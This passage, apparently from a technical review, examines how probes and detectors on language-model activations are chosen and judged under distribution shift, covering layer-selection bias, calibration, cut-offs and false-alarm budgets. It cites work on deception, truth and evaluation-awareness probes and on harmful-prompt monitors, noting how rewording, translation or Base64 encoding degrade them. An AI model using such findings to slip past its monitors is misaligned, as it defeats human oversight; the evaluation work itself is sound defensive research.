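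Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call target validation "oracle" selection. They allowed only 20 looks at the target per algorithm, one for each combination of settings, and did not use the target to decide when to stop training. They point out that the result can be too optimistic, because it uses the target, or too pessimistic, because the limit leaves fewer settings to choose from. The optimism can be large. Researchers had reported gains from several methods on Colored MNIST, a test with handwritten digits whose colour is a misleading cue. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) reports Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's finding that most of these gains vanished when the test environment was not used to choose the model.

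### How much does luck add?

Choosing on the test data also introduces selection bias. Suppose that 80 candidate probes all have a true accuracy of 80%, and a researcher compares them on 500 examples. Each measured accuracy has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2/500), or 0.018, so some candidates will measure 78% and others 82% by chance. The highest of 80 independent draws from a bell curve is, on average, about 2.43 standard errors above the mean. The top-scoring probe will therefore measure about 84.3% on average, but will average only 80% on new examples.

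More examples reduce this bias, and more candidates increase it:

| Examples used to choose | Standard error | Excess of the best of 10 | Excess of the best of 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.0 points | 6.2 points | 9.7 points |
| 500 | 1.8 points | 2.8 points | 4.3 points |
| 2,000 | 0.9 points | 1.4 points | 2.2 points |

These figures assume that the candidates make their errors independently, which real probes don't. Probes from neighbouring layers tend to get the same examples wrong, so their measured accuracies tend to be too high or too low together. If the measured accuracies of every pair of candidates have a correlation of r, the excess is multiplied by √(1 − r). With 500 examples and 80 candidates, it falls from 4.3 points to 3.1 at a correlation of 0.5, and to 1.4 at 0.9. The excess also shrinks if the candidates differ in quality. A probe that is ten points better than all the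 others will be chosen because it is better, and selection will hardly inflate its score.

*Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) shows that the problem can be mild. The researchers chose each model's layer from a short list, and the top three candidates differed by less than 0.015 in partial correlation, the study's measure, so the choice among them hardly mattered. When they scored the chosen layers again on a separate test split, with newly initialised probes, the result was lower in nine of 12 models. The average absolute change was 4.3% of the score. The largest drop was from 0.275 to 0.236, though that may be due more to the test figure averaging three training runs instead of seven.

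Elsewhere the effect was large enough to produce false findings. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026) tested probes on models of brain recordings, in 36 combinations of dataset, model and starting weights. Choosing the layer on validation data instead of test data lowered the reported peak by 0.034 on average and by 0.191 in one case. In nine combinations, an inner layer chosen on test data beat the output layer, but one chosen on validation data did worse than the output layer. In one of these, an advantage of 0.006 became a deficit of 0.139.

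A drop that large is probably only partly due to luck. A layer chosen on validation data can also really be worse on the test data, especially if the two sets differ. The lower figure is still the right one to report, because a user would have to choose a layer the same way and would sometimes choose badly too.

The advantage of an inner layer remained in 11 combinations. The largest advantage was 0.202, but a model with random weights showed the same pattern across layers in that combination. The study therefore attributes that advantage to the architecture and recommends plotting the random model beside the trained one. Choosing the layer properly removes selection bias but doesn't explain why the chosen layer works.

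### Reference scores that are too high or too low

Selection luck in a reference score works against the transferred probe. Take the 80 equal candidates again, now trained on the target dataset, and a transferred probe with a true accuracy of 72%. The reference should be 80%, which gives a recovered accuracy of 90%. Here is what happens with two flawed references:

| How the researcher gets the reference | Reference score | Recovered accuracy |
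|---|---|---|
| Choose among the 80 on validation data, score on test data | 80% | 90% |
| Choose and score on the same 500 examples | 84.3% | 85% |
| Choose among a few early-layer probes on validation data, score on test data | 70% | 103%, or 100% with the cap |

In the last row, the researcher tried only layers where truth is hard to read. The best probe from these layers gets 70%, and the transferred probe looks perfect because it is compared with this weak probe.

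*How well do truth probes generalise?* scores its reference probes on separate test data, which prevents the error in the middle row but not the one in the last row. A fresh test set can correct a mediocre probe's score, but it doesn't help if nobody trained a better probe. Researchers can only guard against that by trying a wide enough range of layers and methods, using enough training labels, and publishing a list of what they tried. A similar score from another study on the same dataset also helps.

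A small validation set can lower the reference score in another way. If the candidate probes differ in quality but the set is too small to tell them apart, a mediocre one will often score highest on it. That probe's test score will be accurate, but lower than the best candidate's would have been.

The reference score can be noisy even without any selection. A forum post, *Cross dataset transfer evaluation of deception probes*, reports that a single split into training and test data gave same-dataset scores from 0.88 to 0.97, depending on the random seed. The validation set contained only about 17 honest dialogues. A transferred probe with an AUROC of 0.70 would recover 80% of the lowest score and 72% of the highest, or 53% and 43% after correcting for chance. The post therefore switches to five-fold cross-validation, keeping each dialogue within one fold, so that every dialogue contributes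 to the test score once. Picking the seed with the highest score would have biased the reference upwards.

Cross-validation doesn't remove selection bias by itself. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) trained and tested probes on reworded statements, for example with typos, in translation or in Yoda's word order. Since the training and test statements had the same distortion, each result is what a transfer study would use as a reference score. These scores fell as the text became less like ordinary writing. For each model and type of probe, they report the best layer under six-fold cross-validation. If the same folds are used to choose the layer and to score it, the score still benefits from some luck, though this should matter little on a large dataset. To remove this bias, one can hold out each fold in turn, choose the layer using the other folds, and score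 it on the held-out fold.

### Do source validation scores predict transfer?

Source validation chooses a probe without using target labels, but it works well only if the probe that does best on the source also tends to do well on the target. Mallen and colleagues tested this with their quirky models by plotting each probe's AUROC on easy Alice questions against its AUROC on hard Bob questions. Whether this held depended on the training method.

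The source score predicted transfer well for CCS and CRC, two methods that learn their direction without labels. CRC takes the difference between the activations for a statement and its negation, and uses the direction along which these differences vary most. The relationship was much weaker for the supervised probes. Many had nearly perfect source scores, but their transfer scores ranged from high to very low.

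This is probably because a supervised probe can reach a high source score by detecting either the correct answer or the answer the model is about to give, and validating on Alice prompts cannot show which it has learned. Some supervised probes from later layers reproduced Bob's mistakes, which CCS and CRC rarely did.

Predictable transfer is useful, but it doesn't make these methods the better choice. Their scores on the source were low, and each closed only 54% of the gap between floor and ceiling, compared with 75% for the best supervised method.

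Later work on other tasks found the same weakness in source scores. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026), which studies probes for a model's uncertainty, found that probes on most layers do about equally well in distribution, so source validation data would barely distinguish them. On shifted data, probes on the early and final layers do much worse than those on the middle layers, and the difference grows with the size of the shift. Many earlier studies used the final layer by default.

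Source scores can also rank whole methods in the wrong order. In *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026) predicted whether a language model's verdict on a piece of code was right. For gpt-oss-20b, a linear probe had an AUROC of 0.83 on the programming benchmark that supplied its training data, and 0.48 on another benchmark. The probability that the model gave to its own verdict, which needs no training, scored 0.57 on the first benchmark and 0.60 on the second.

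### The earliest informative layer

Mallen and colleagues propose a rule for choosing a layer when many of them have similar source scores. Instead of taking the layer with the highest score, it takes the earliest one that comes close. A layer l counts as informative if

AUROC(l) − 0.5 ≥ 0.95 × (AUROC_max − 0.5)

where both AUROC values come from source validation data and AUROC_max is the highest value at any layer. In words, the layer must have at least 95% of the best layer's advantage over chance. For example, with invented scores:

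| Layer | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 20 | 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source validation AUROC | 0.60 | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

The best layer's AUROC is 0.49 above chance, so a layer counts as informative if its AUROC is at least 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.49, or 0.966. Layer 12 is the earliest to reach this. Choosing the layer with the highest score would give layer 20, where the probe scores 0.02 higher on the source but is more likely to read the model's planned answer. If no layer qualifies, which can happen only when every layer is below chance, the rule selects the middle layer.

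Applying the rule requires no target labels, but its design drew on transfer results. Mallen and colleagues proposed it after finding that middle layers generalised better than late ones in the same quirky models they used to test it, as others had found elsewhere. Their results are therefore a slightly generous test of the rule, and a trial on models that had no influence on its design would be more convincing. The rule also assumes that the useful representation appears earlier in the network than the misleading one, which makes sense when the danger is that a probe reads the model's output. The early-layer city probes from the first section had almost perfect source scores but ranked negated statements backwards, so the rule could easily have picked a bad layer for them.

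### When source validation picks the wrong detector

A study from 2024 shows how far a good validation score can mislead. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, first reproduced what was then common practice. They trained probes for Llama-2-7b-chat on TruthfulQA, tuned their settings on its validation data, and tested them on TruthfulQA and on eight other datasets:

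| Method | Accuracy on TruthfulQA | Average accuracy on the other eight |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression probe | 82.3% | 54.4% |
| Fine-tuned model | 79.5% | 56.5% |
| Difference-in-means probe | 77.1% | 50.7% |
| Asking the model whether the answer is correct | 63.0% | 63.3% |

On TruthfulQA, the best probe beat the simple question by 19 points. On the other datasets it scored nine points lower than the simple question, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Results on held-out TruthfulQA data didn't reveal this drop. The experiment doesn't show how much of the drop was due to the tuning, because the probe's weights also came from TruthfulQA.

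Liu and colleagues then trained probes on 41 datasets covering 14 kinds of task and tested them on the same eight datasets, which belong to three other kinds. They tuned the settings only on the training tasks. Average accuracy rose to 69.2% for logistic regression and 70.5% for difference-in-means, compared with 64.8% for asking the model. These results are much better grounds for a claim about generalisation, since neither the weights nor the settings came from the test tasks. The decision to read the outputs of attention heads, which are components within a layer, may have been less strict, because Liu and colleagues made it after preliminary experiments and defend it with a comparison of accuracy on the test tasks.

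Their method also trains a separate probe on each of the model's 1,024 attention heads and, for each training dataset, keeps the one or two that do best on 100 validation examples. If all the probes had a true accuracy of 70% and made independent errors, the best validation score would be about 15 points too high. This doesn't bias the published results, because Liu and colleagues don't report those scores, but it means that some heads were probably chosen by luck.

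Even with so many training datasets, choosing a method by its in-distribution score would have led to the wrong choice. When Liu and colleagues added training data from the eight test datasets, logistic regression beat difference-in-means by seven points. On tasks absent from the training data, it was one point behind, or five points behind with another model, Mistral-7B.

A more extreme case comes from text classifiers, which use an article's words instead of a model's activations. Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, examined a popular dataset of real and fake news. All of its real articles came from one news agency and the fake ones from other outlets, so a classifier can do well by recognising the agency's style. Verma trained classifiers on some topics, chose among them using validation articles on the same topics, and tested them on other topics. Verma measured performance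 with F1, the harmonic mean of the true-positive rate and the share of flagged articles that are fake.

DistilBERT, a small language model that Verma fine-tuned for the task, had an average validation F1 of 0.9999 over five training runs. On new topics its average F1 was 0.26. Only 12% of those articles were fake, so calling every article fake would have scored 0.21. One of the five runs compares with a simple classifier based on word counts as follows:

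| Test | Word-count classifier | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Validation F1, familiar topics | 0.993 | 0.9995 |
| F1 on new topics | 0.81 | 0.26 |
| F1 on new topics with an oracle cut-off | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| AUROC on new topics | 0.987 | 0.965 |

Most of DistilBERT's collapse comes from a cut-off that no longer suits the data, which the next section discusses. But DistilBERT also ranked the new articles less well than the simpler classifier did, so selecting on validation data had led to the classifier that was worse on every measure. Verma attributes this to the more powerful model having learned the agency's style more precisely and lost more when style stopped being a reliable guide.

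### Choosing on a third dataset

If source data are a poor guide and target labels are missing, a researcher can choose the probe using a third dataset. *OoD-Bench* (2021) describes this option, which assumes that models that generalise well to the third dataset will also generalise well to the target. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* tried it with hospital data. In some of its experiments, the strength of a misleading correlation in the validation data was between its strengths in the training and test data. With several source datasets, a researcher can also leave out each in turn, as in the previous section, and choose the settings that do best on average on the datasets left out.

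Verma's results show how the assumption can fail. Besides testing the classifiers on new topics, Verma trained them on older articles and tested them on later ones. DistilBERT scored 0.992 on the later articles and the word-count classifier 0.977. A researcher who used later articles as the third dataset would have chosen DistilBERT again, with more confidence than before. The agency's style had not changed over time, so the later articles still contained the misleading cue. A third dataset is useful only if the cue that will fail on the target also fails on that dataset, and researchers need some idea of what the cue is to choose such a dataset.

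For some targets, no selection method helps. When Verma tested the three classifiers on short political claims from another source, their AUROCs were between 0.54 and 0.57.

*Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) uses only source validation in its comparisons, because target validation leaks information about the test data, but adds that source validation may not be the best way to choose a model. Both points seem right for probes too. Source validation is the fair way to measure how well a procedure works without target labels, but someone building a real detector should use any labelled target data they have, even a small sample.

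### How three studies chose their layer

The choice of layer is where these problems arise most often in work on probes, and recent studies have handled it quite differently.

Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, looked for signs that Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct can tell a test from real use. They trained a probe on each of six datasets at each of the model's 80 layers, which gave 480 probes. For each training set, they chose the layer with the highest AUROC on one part of the Situational Awareness Dataset (SAD) and reported that AUROC, so each reported value is the highest of 80 on the data used to choose the layer. The values ranged from 0.642 to 0.829, and the highest came from a probe whose training data was also from SAD.

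The selection was probably not all luck, because the four best probes came from layers 23 and 24, and probes that scored well by luck would be more scattered across layers. Nguyen and colleagues also compared their preferred probe, which scored 0.816, with random directions at the same layer, which scored 0.517. A stricter comparison would have also picked the best random direction from all 80 layers. Their results on other datasets are better evidence of generalisation, since they had already chosen the layer using SAD, but they used the scores on several of these datasets to pick their preferred probe from the final six. They then tried that probe on deception datasets, which they had not used to choose the layer or the probe.

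In *DRIFT*, Bhatnagar, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained small neural networks on a model's activations to predict whether it would answer a question correctly. They used the best layer for each combination of method, model and dataset in their main results, but used layer 19 of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct for all the transfer tests because, they explain, tuning the layer on the target would invalidate the claim that the tests were out of distribution. Most of the transfer scores fell between 0.72 and 0.88 when the detector used only the question.

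A fixed layer can't be adapted to each target, so this design supports a much stronger claim than choosing the best layer per target would. However, Bhatnagar and colleagues don't explain why they chose layer 19. They also compared all the layers on WebQuestions, one of the four target datasets, and performance peaked around layer 20. If they chose layer 19 because of that comparison, the choice used some target information. The effect is probably small, because one layer had to serve every pair of datasets and neighbouring layers gave similar results. Knowing that layer 19 worked here would be of little help with another model. On WebQuestions, performance peaked at layer 14 of 32 for Llama-2-7B and around layer 28 of 35 for Gemma-3-4B.

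Campos and colleagues have the strictest design of the three. For scores on familiar data, they chose the layer using four fifths of the programming problems, tested it on the remaining fifth, and repeated this over 20 random splits. For shifted data, they chose the layer using familiar data alone, so the results can support a claim about users who have no labels for the new programming language or benchmark. With Qwen3-Coder-30B, the ordinary probe's average AUROC fell from 0.76 to 0.67 when the programming language changed. The average for another probe, which reads only a small part of the activations that controls the model's verdict, fell from 0.76 to 0.73.

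There were at least 25 layers to choose from for the ordinary probe and no more than seven for the other. More choice could help or hurt under a shift, because the layer that is best on familiar data may transfer badly. Campos and colleagues therefore also looked at the ordinary probe's best layer on the shifted data, an oracle choice that uses that data's labels. In 13 of 18 comparisons, most versions of the other probe still beat it. Using the labels is legitimate here because it favours the ordinary probe, which they argue is worse.

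## Why can a probe rank new examples well and still fail at its old cut-off?

On new data, a probe's scores can all shift up or down together, which leaves its AUROC unchanged but makes many of its classifications at a fixed cut-off wrong.

Suppose that the negatives' scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 0, the positives' scores follow one with a mean of 2, and both have a standard deviation of 1. Half of the examples are positive, so the most accurate cut-off is 1, halfway between the two means. On a new dataset, every score is 1.5 higher:

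| | Original data, cut-off 1 | New data, cut-off 1 | New data, cut-off 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| TPR | 84% | 99% | 84% |
| FPR | 16% | 69% | 16% |
| Accuracy | 84% | 65% | 84% |

The probe separates the classes as well as before, and raising the cut-off by 1.5 restores all the original figures. If the scores had fallen by 1.5 instead, accuracy at the old cut-off would also be 65%, but almost all the errors would be missed positives. The probe would catch only 31% of the positives and flag fewer than 1% of the negatives.

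Linear probes can easily produce such a shift. The score is w·a, so if the average activation on the new data differs from the old average by d, the average score changes by w·d. Training fits w to separate the two classes in the source data, and nothing in training keeps w·d small for a topic, language or format that the source data don't contain.

### When only the class balance changes

A cut-off can also become unsuitable when the scores within each class stay the same. In the original data above, if a share p of the examples is positive, the most accurate cut-off is

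1 + ½ ln((1 − p)/p)

The most accurate cut-off is the score at which an example is equally likely to be positive or negative. That score is 1 when half the examples are positive, and 2.1 when one in ten is. In the second case, moving the cut-off from 1 to 2.1 raises accuracy from 84% to 93%, but the probe then catches only 46% of the positives. Someone who wants to catch rare attacks would probably leave the cut-off at 1.

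Class balance also affects F1, because a smaller share of the flagged examples is positive when positives are rare. At a cut-off of 1, F1 is 0.84 when half of the examples are positive and 0.51 when one in ten is. So a fall in F1 from one dataset to another may be due entirely to a difference in class balance.

### Three failures and their repairs

| Failure | Sign of it on the new data | Possible repair |
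|---|---|---|
| Lost or reversed ranking | Lower AUROC | A probe with different training data, layer or method |
| Lost calibration | Far more or fewer than 80% of the examples given a probability of 80% are positive | A new conversion from scores to probabilities |
| Unsuitable cut-off | Many errors that another cut-off would avoid | A new cut-off |

The shift in scores described above makes the probe miscalibrated as well as making its old cut-off wrong. On the original data, an example with a score of 2.5 has a 95% chance of being positive, but on the new data the chance is 50%. Calibration can also fail without changing any classifications. If an overconfident probe gives a probability of 99% where it should give 80%, and 1% where it should give 20%, a cut-off of 50% still classifies the examples the same way.

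Platt scaling is a common way to repair calibration. It uses labelled examples to fit a curve, 1/(1 + e^−(αs + β)), that turns a score s into a probability. Only α and β have to be fitted, so this takes far fewer labels than training a new probe. In the shifted example, changing β is enough to repair the calibration.

Platt scaling can't repair a lost ranking. An increasing curve keeps the scores in the same order, so AUROC doesn't change. A positive that scores 0.3 will still rank below a negative that scores 0.7. Each cut-off on the new scale also corresponds to one on the old scale, so rescaling adds no new combinations of TPR and FPR. A decreasing curve would correct a reversed ranking, but someone needs target labels to know that the ranking is reversed. Neither kind of curve improves a ranking that is at chance.

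A probe's ranking can also get worse in ways that matter in use while its AUROC barely changes. When David and colleagues added a few typing errors to each prompt, their linear probe's AUROC fell only from 0.998 to 0.993, but the share of attacks it caught at an FPR of 1% fell from 97% to 85%, even with a new cut-off.

### All three failures in one study

In *Measuring the Wrong Thing*, Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026) measured ranking, calibration and cut-off transfer separately for a score that detects harmful prompts. The score comes from attention in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, not from a linear probe on its activations. The researchers inserted three artificial tokens near the start of the prompt and recorded how much weight each of the model's 1,024 attention heads gave to them from the end of the prompt. XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, turned these weights into a score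 between 0 and 1.

They trained the score on 1,000 harmless and 1,000 harmful prompts from the BeaverTails dataset. They tested it on other BeaverTails prompts, on reworded and translated versions of these, and on WildJailbreak, a separate set of adversarially worded prompts. They applied every rewording and translation to both classes so that the change itself wouldn't indicate the label.

| Test data | AUROC | Calibration error | F1 at the frozen cut-off | F1 with a cut-off moved using target labels |
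|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 0.985 | 0.045 | 0.925 | 0.937 |
| English round trip (control) | 0.987 | 0.041 | 0.950 | 0.950 |
| Reworded | 0.858 | 0.203 | 0.734 | 0.769 |
| WildJailbreak | 0.850 | 0.366 | 0.559 | 0.664 |
| Chinese | 0.802 | 0.247 | 0.731 | 0.719 |
| French | 0.778 | 0.232 | 0.688 | 0.749 |

The calibration error here is the expected calibration error (ECE). Examples are grouped by predicted probability, and the ECE is the average gap between each group's mean prediction and its actual share of positives, weighted by group size.

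On WildJailbreak, AUROC fell by 0.135 and F1 at the frozen cut-off fell by 0.366. Luo and colleagues conclude that cut-offs fail before rankings do. These two falls are weak evidence for that, because AUROC and F1 have different scales and F1 also depends on class balance. The last two columns are easier to compare. Moving the cut-off recovered 0.105 of the 0.366 lost in F1, less than a third. On the Chinese prompts, the moved cut-off did slightly worse than the frozen one, which can happen when the labelled sample differs slightly from the rest of the data.

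Luo and colleagues reweighted the examples so that harmful and harmless prompts counted equally in every dataset, which let them separate the effect of class balance. They then chose the best cut-off on the source data and applied it to WildJailbreak. F1 was 0.790, compared with 0.796 for the best possible cut-off. For this score, most of the cut-off problem on WildJailbreak disappeared once the classes were balanced and a good source cut-off was used. The calibration error fell from 0.366 to 0.149, which is still high.

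Balancing the classes helped less with some of the other scores in the study, including one based on HiddenDetect, a published detector, and one based on the direction in the activations associated with refusing a request. In the worst case, F1 was still 0.420 at the source cut-off, compared with 0.725 at the best one.

### Rescaling with source data alone

Luo and colleagues also tried Platt scaling without target labels. They fitted the curve on held-out BeaverTails prompts and applied it unchanged to the other datasets:

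| Test data | AUROC | Calibration error before | Calibration error after |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 0.985 | 0.045 | 0.009 |
| Reworded | 0.858 | 0.203 | 0.065 |
| WildJailbreak | 0.850 | 0.366 | 0.146 |
| English round trip (control) | 0.987 | 0.041 | 0.171 |
| Base64 | 0.507 | 0.708 | 0.283 |
| Japanese | 0.228 | 0.479 | 0.340 |

On WildJailbreak, the rescaled score reached an F1 of 0.667. Moving the cut-off with target labels gave about the same F1, and an oracle cut-off gave 0.678. A cut-off of 0.5 on the new scale corresponds to a different cut-off on the old scale, so some of the original failure came from using 0.5 on a score that had never been calibrated.

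But the same curve quadrupled the calibration error on the control, the round-trip prompts. The score ranked these prompts as well as the original ones, and its probabilities were already about right, so rescaling made them too cautious. Without target labels, no one could have known whether the curve would help or harm a given dataset.

The Base64 row shows that a lower calibration error doesn't always mean a more useful score. Base64 encodes text as letters, digits and a few symbols. When prompts were encoded this way, the score no longer separated harmful prompts from harmless ones, but rescaling still reduced the calibration error by more than half. A score that gave every prompt the same probability, equal to the share of harmful prompts, would have a calibration error of zero but couldn't separate the two groups.

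Luo and colleagues also show how a badly designed test could have hidden this failure. When they encoded only the harmful prompts, AUROC was between 0.85 and 0.89 for Base64 and two simple ciphers. A measure of how evenly the characters are distributed, which uses no model, scored at least 0.997 on the same test.

On the Japanese prompts, the ranking reversed, and the harmful prompts got the lower scores. Luo and colleagues attribute this to the translation software, whose output was 2.4 times as repetitive from one prompt to the next as the English originals. That repetition makes the dataset a poor test of whether the score works on Japanese prompts, but it doesn't explain why the ranking reversed.

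It can be hard to tell from a classifier's scores alone that it no longer ranks examples well. Luo and colleagues cite an experiment in which noise lowered a safety classifier's AUROC from 0.85 to 0.50 while its average confidence fell by only 14%.

### Linear classifiers lost more of the ranking

The results above depend on the decision trees. When Luo and colleagues gave the same attention values to linear classifiers, AUROC on the source data stayed near 0.98, but the averages on the shifted data were lower:

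| Classifier | Mean AUROC on shifted data |
|---|---|
| XGBoost | 0.75 |
| Linear support vector machine | 0.64 |
| Logistic regression | 0.55 |

Logistic regression averaged 0.55, so it had lost nearly all of its ability to rank examples, and a new cut-off would have helped little. Cut-offs therefore don't always fail before ranking does. These classifiers use attention values as input, so the results also don't show how well a linear probe on activations would do.

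In the medical-question experiments in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, rewriting textbook statements in other styles lowered the probes' AUROC by only about 0.10 on average. But for one of the four models, the best cut-off ranged from 0.04 in one style to 1.00 in another. Some of this variation may be noise, since each style had only 200 test statements and several cut-offs can give almost the same accuracy. The average calibration error was 0.341, and Platt scaling reduced it to 0.135. Isotonic regression, which can fit any increasing curve, reduced it only to 0.234, probably because it overfitted the small calibration sample.

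### Where to put the cut-off in a transfer test

Studies that report accuracy or F1 on new data have to put the cut-off somewhere. There are five common choices:

| Source of the cut-off | What it requires from the target | What the result measures |
|---|---|---|
| Source validation data | nothing | the probe and cut-off as a user would receive them |
| Fixed at a probability of 0.5 | nothing | the probe with its default cut-off |
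| Some labelled target examples | labels for examples outside the test | the probe after a small adjustment |
| The centre of the target scores | unlabelled examples and a known class balance | the direction, if the assumed balance is right |
| The test labels (oracle) | labels for the whole test set | the most that any cut-off could achieve |

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* tested a frozen cut-off and the default one on probes for unsafe prompts. The frozen cut-off caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest, the training dataset, but only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench, depending on the model, because those prompts received lower scores. The default cut-off wrongly flagged 29% to 42% of the OR-Bench prompts that sound dangerous but are harmless. A better cut-off would not have fully solved either problem, because the probes also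 ranked the OR-Bench prompts less well than those in XSTest.

Only probes that output a probability have a default cut-off of 0.5. Difference-in-means gives a direction but no cut-off, so the medical study sets the cut-off halfway between the average scores of the two classes in the training data.

In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It’s Lying*, an early study of truth probes, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) used some labelled target examples to set the cut-off after the default failed. They had trained small neural networks on the activations of OPT-6.7b, a language model from Meta, using 6,084 true and false statements about six topics. They then tested the networks on 245 sentences that OPT had written, of which 48.6% were true. At the default cut-off of 0.5, the networks classified about 70% of the sentences as true.

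Azaria and Mitchell therefore used 30% of the sentences, about 74, to choose a new cut-off and tested on the rest:

| Layer | AUROC | Accuracy at 0.5 | Average new cut-off | Accuracy at the new cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 (middle) | 0.66 | 56% | 0.81 | 65% |
| 20 | 0.72 | 60% | 0.91 | 66% |
| 24 | 0.74 | 61% | 0.88 | 70% |
| 28 | 0.76 | 64% | 0.88 | 71% |
| 32 (last) | 0.76 | 62% | 0.87 | 71% |

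If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.76 allows an accuracy of at most about 69% on balanced classes. The later layers slightly exceeded that with the new cut-offs, so moving the cut-offs further would probably have helped little. To do much better, the networks would have needed to rank the examples better.

Azaria and Mitchell suggest that the networks classified any plausible sentence as true. But anything that raised the scores overall could explain the high cut-offs. A comparison classifier that used sentence representations from BERT, a different language model, needed an even higher cut-off, 0.94. This suggests that at least some of the rise came from the sentences themselves, not from anything particular to OPT's activations.

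Marks and Tegmark write that they always centre their data and use probes without a constant term. For their plots, they subtract each dataset's own mean activation, and they presumably did the same for the transfer tests. With such a probe, a cut-off of zero on centred activations is the same as a cut-off at the dataset's average score before centring. In the shifted example at the start of this section, that average is 2.5, which is also the best cut-off, so centring finds it without labels.

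Using the average score as the cut-off works here because half of the examples are positive. If only one in ten were positive in the original data, the average score would be 0.2. A cut-off there would give an FPR of 42% and an accuracy of 62%, compared with 84% accuracy at the old cut-off of 1. On real traffic, where almost everything is harmless, a monitor with its cut-off at the average score would flag nearly half of the harmless text. If the share of positives is known to be one in ten, flagging the top-scoring tenth gives 92% accuracy in this example. However, the share of attacks in new traffic is usually unknown.

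Both of these 2023 studies also adjusted the cut-off for their prompting baselines without using labels. Marks and Tegmark set it so that half the statements were classified as true, which improved accuracy by a few percentage points. Azaria and Mitchell compared each statement's score with the average.

**Oracle cut-offs.** An oracle cut-off is the one that scores best on the test data, so its score is partly luck. Even a useless probe gets about 54% on average with 200 balanced test examples, and about 51% with 2,000. The two datasets for which *How well do truth probes generalise?* used oracle cut-offs each had well over a thousand statements in the original collection, so luck should have added little there. The larger problem is that users can't choose a cut-off this way without labels for the new data. In Verma's fake-news audit, for example, only someone with the labels could have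 found the cut-off that rescued DistilBERT's F1.

### Should the cut-off move with the dataset?

David and colleagues kept their probe's cut-off at 0.5 when they held out one dataset at a time, because they wanted to test the probe as it would work for a user who has no data to recalibrate it. Choosing a cut-off for each dataset would test the recalibration as well as the probe, "conflating probe quality with calibration skill".

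Another reason is that most of their datasets contain only harmful or only harmless prompts. A cut-off above every score gives 100% accuracy on a harmless dataset, as does a cut-off below every score on a harmful one. If each dataset had its own best cut-off, every probe would reach 100% accuracy on all of these datasets, including the tool-use conversations, where every probe failed with a cut-off of 0.5.

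However, keeping the old cut-off can make a useful direction look useless. If the scores in the opening example had risen by 4 instead of 1.5, accuracy at the old cut-off would be 50%, no better than guessing, while AUROC would still be 0.92. A researcher who looked only at accuracy might conclude that the model represents the property differently in the new data and discard a probe that needed only a new cut-off. Marks and Tegmark wanted to know whether different datasets share a truth direction, so they had good reason to remove differences in the average activation between datasets.

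Both arguments seem right, but for different claims. AUROC or a centred cut-off can test whether a direction carries over to new data. A claim that a detector works without adjustment needs a cut-off fixed before anyone looks at the new data. David and colleagues use both kinds of test. To measure how much typing errors reduced a probe's performance on held-out datasets, they reset the cut-off for each dataset to give an FPR of 1%, because they wanted to compare the same probe with and without the errors.

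The most realistic test of a detector uses only the data its users will have. If they can label 50 or 100 new examples before switching it on, a study should use the same number to move the cut-off, and also report the result at the old cut-off so that users can see how much the labelling helps. For Azaria and Mitchell's layer-28 network, moving the cut-off with about 74 labels raised accuracy from 64% to 71%. Many users have plenty of harmless text but no examples of what they want to catch, so they can set a cut-off only by limiting false alarms.

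## Does a cut-off set on one kind of harmless text hold on another?

A cut-off limits false alarms if only a small share of harmless text scores above it. The largest share allowed is the false-alarm budget. A cut-off set to meet this budget on one kind of harmless text should flag about the same share of new text of that kind. On other kinds, it often flags several times the budget, and occasionally less.

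### Why false-alarm budgets are small

Suppose that one message in 10,000 is an attack and that a probe has a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 1%. A million messages then include 100 attacks and 999,900 harmless messages. The probe catches 95 of the attacks and wrongly flags 9,999 harmless messages, which is about 105 false alarms for every true one. The general formula is

false alarms per true alarm = (1 − p) × FPR / (p × TPR)

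where p is the share of attacks. With the same p and TPR, the result depends on the FPR as follows:

| FPR | False alarms per million messages | False alarms per attack caught |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 49,995 | 526 |
| 1% | 9,999 | 105 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 11 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 1 |

Improving the TPR hardly helps. At an FPR of 1%, even a probe that caught every attack would raise 100 false alarms for each true alarm. This is because attacks are rare. If one message in ten were an attack, the same probe would raise about one false alarm for every ten true ones.

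The acceptable FPR depends on what happens after an alarm. People can't keep reading 10,000 flagged messages to find 95 attacks. But if flagged messages go to a larger, more expensive model for a second check, an FPR of 1% means that model has to process about one message in a hundred, which may be affordable. Studies of monitors therefore often report the TPR at an FPR of 1% or 5%. AUROC is a poor substitute because it averages over all false-positive rates, including those no one would accept.

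### Taking the cut-off from harmless data

The cut-off is based on the probe's scores on a calibration set of harmless prompts. For a false-positive budget of α, it is the (1 − α) quantile of those scores. With 200 prompts, ten score above the cut-off at a budget of 5%, and only two at a budget of 1%. The next section discusses how reliable a cut-off based on so few prompts can be.

When many records have the same score, a cut-off can flag fewer harmless records than its budget allows. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026), the language model Kimi K3 rated the harmfulness of AI agents' activity in whole numbers from 0 to 100. At the 1% setting, it flagged only 23 of 3,846 harmless records, or 0.6%, because lowering the cut-off by one point can add a whole group of tied records.

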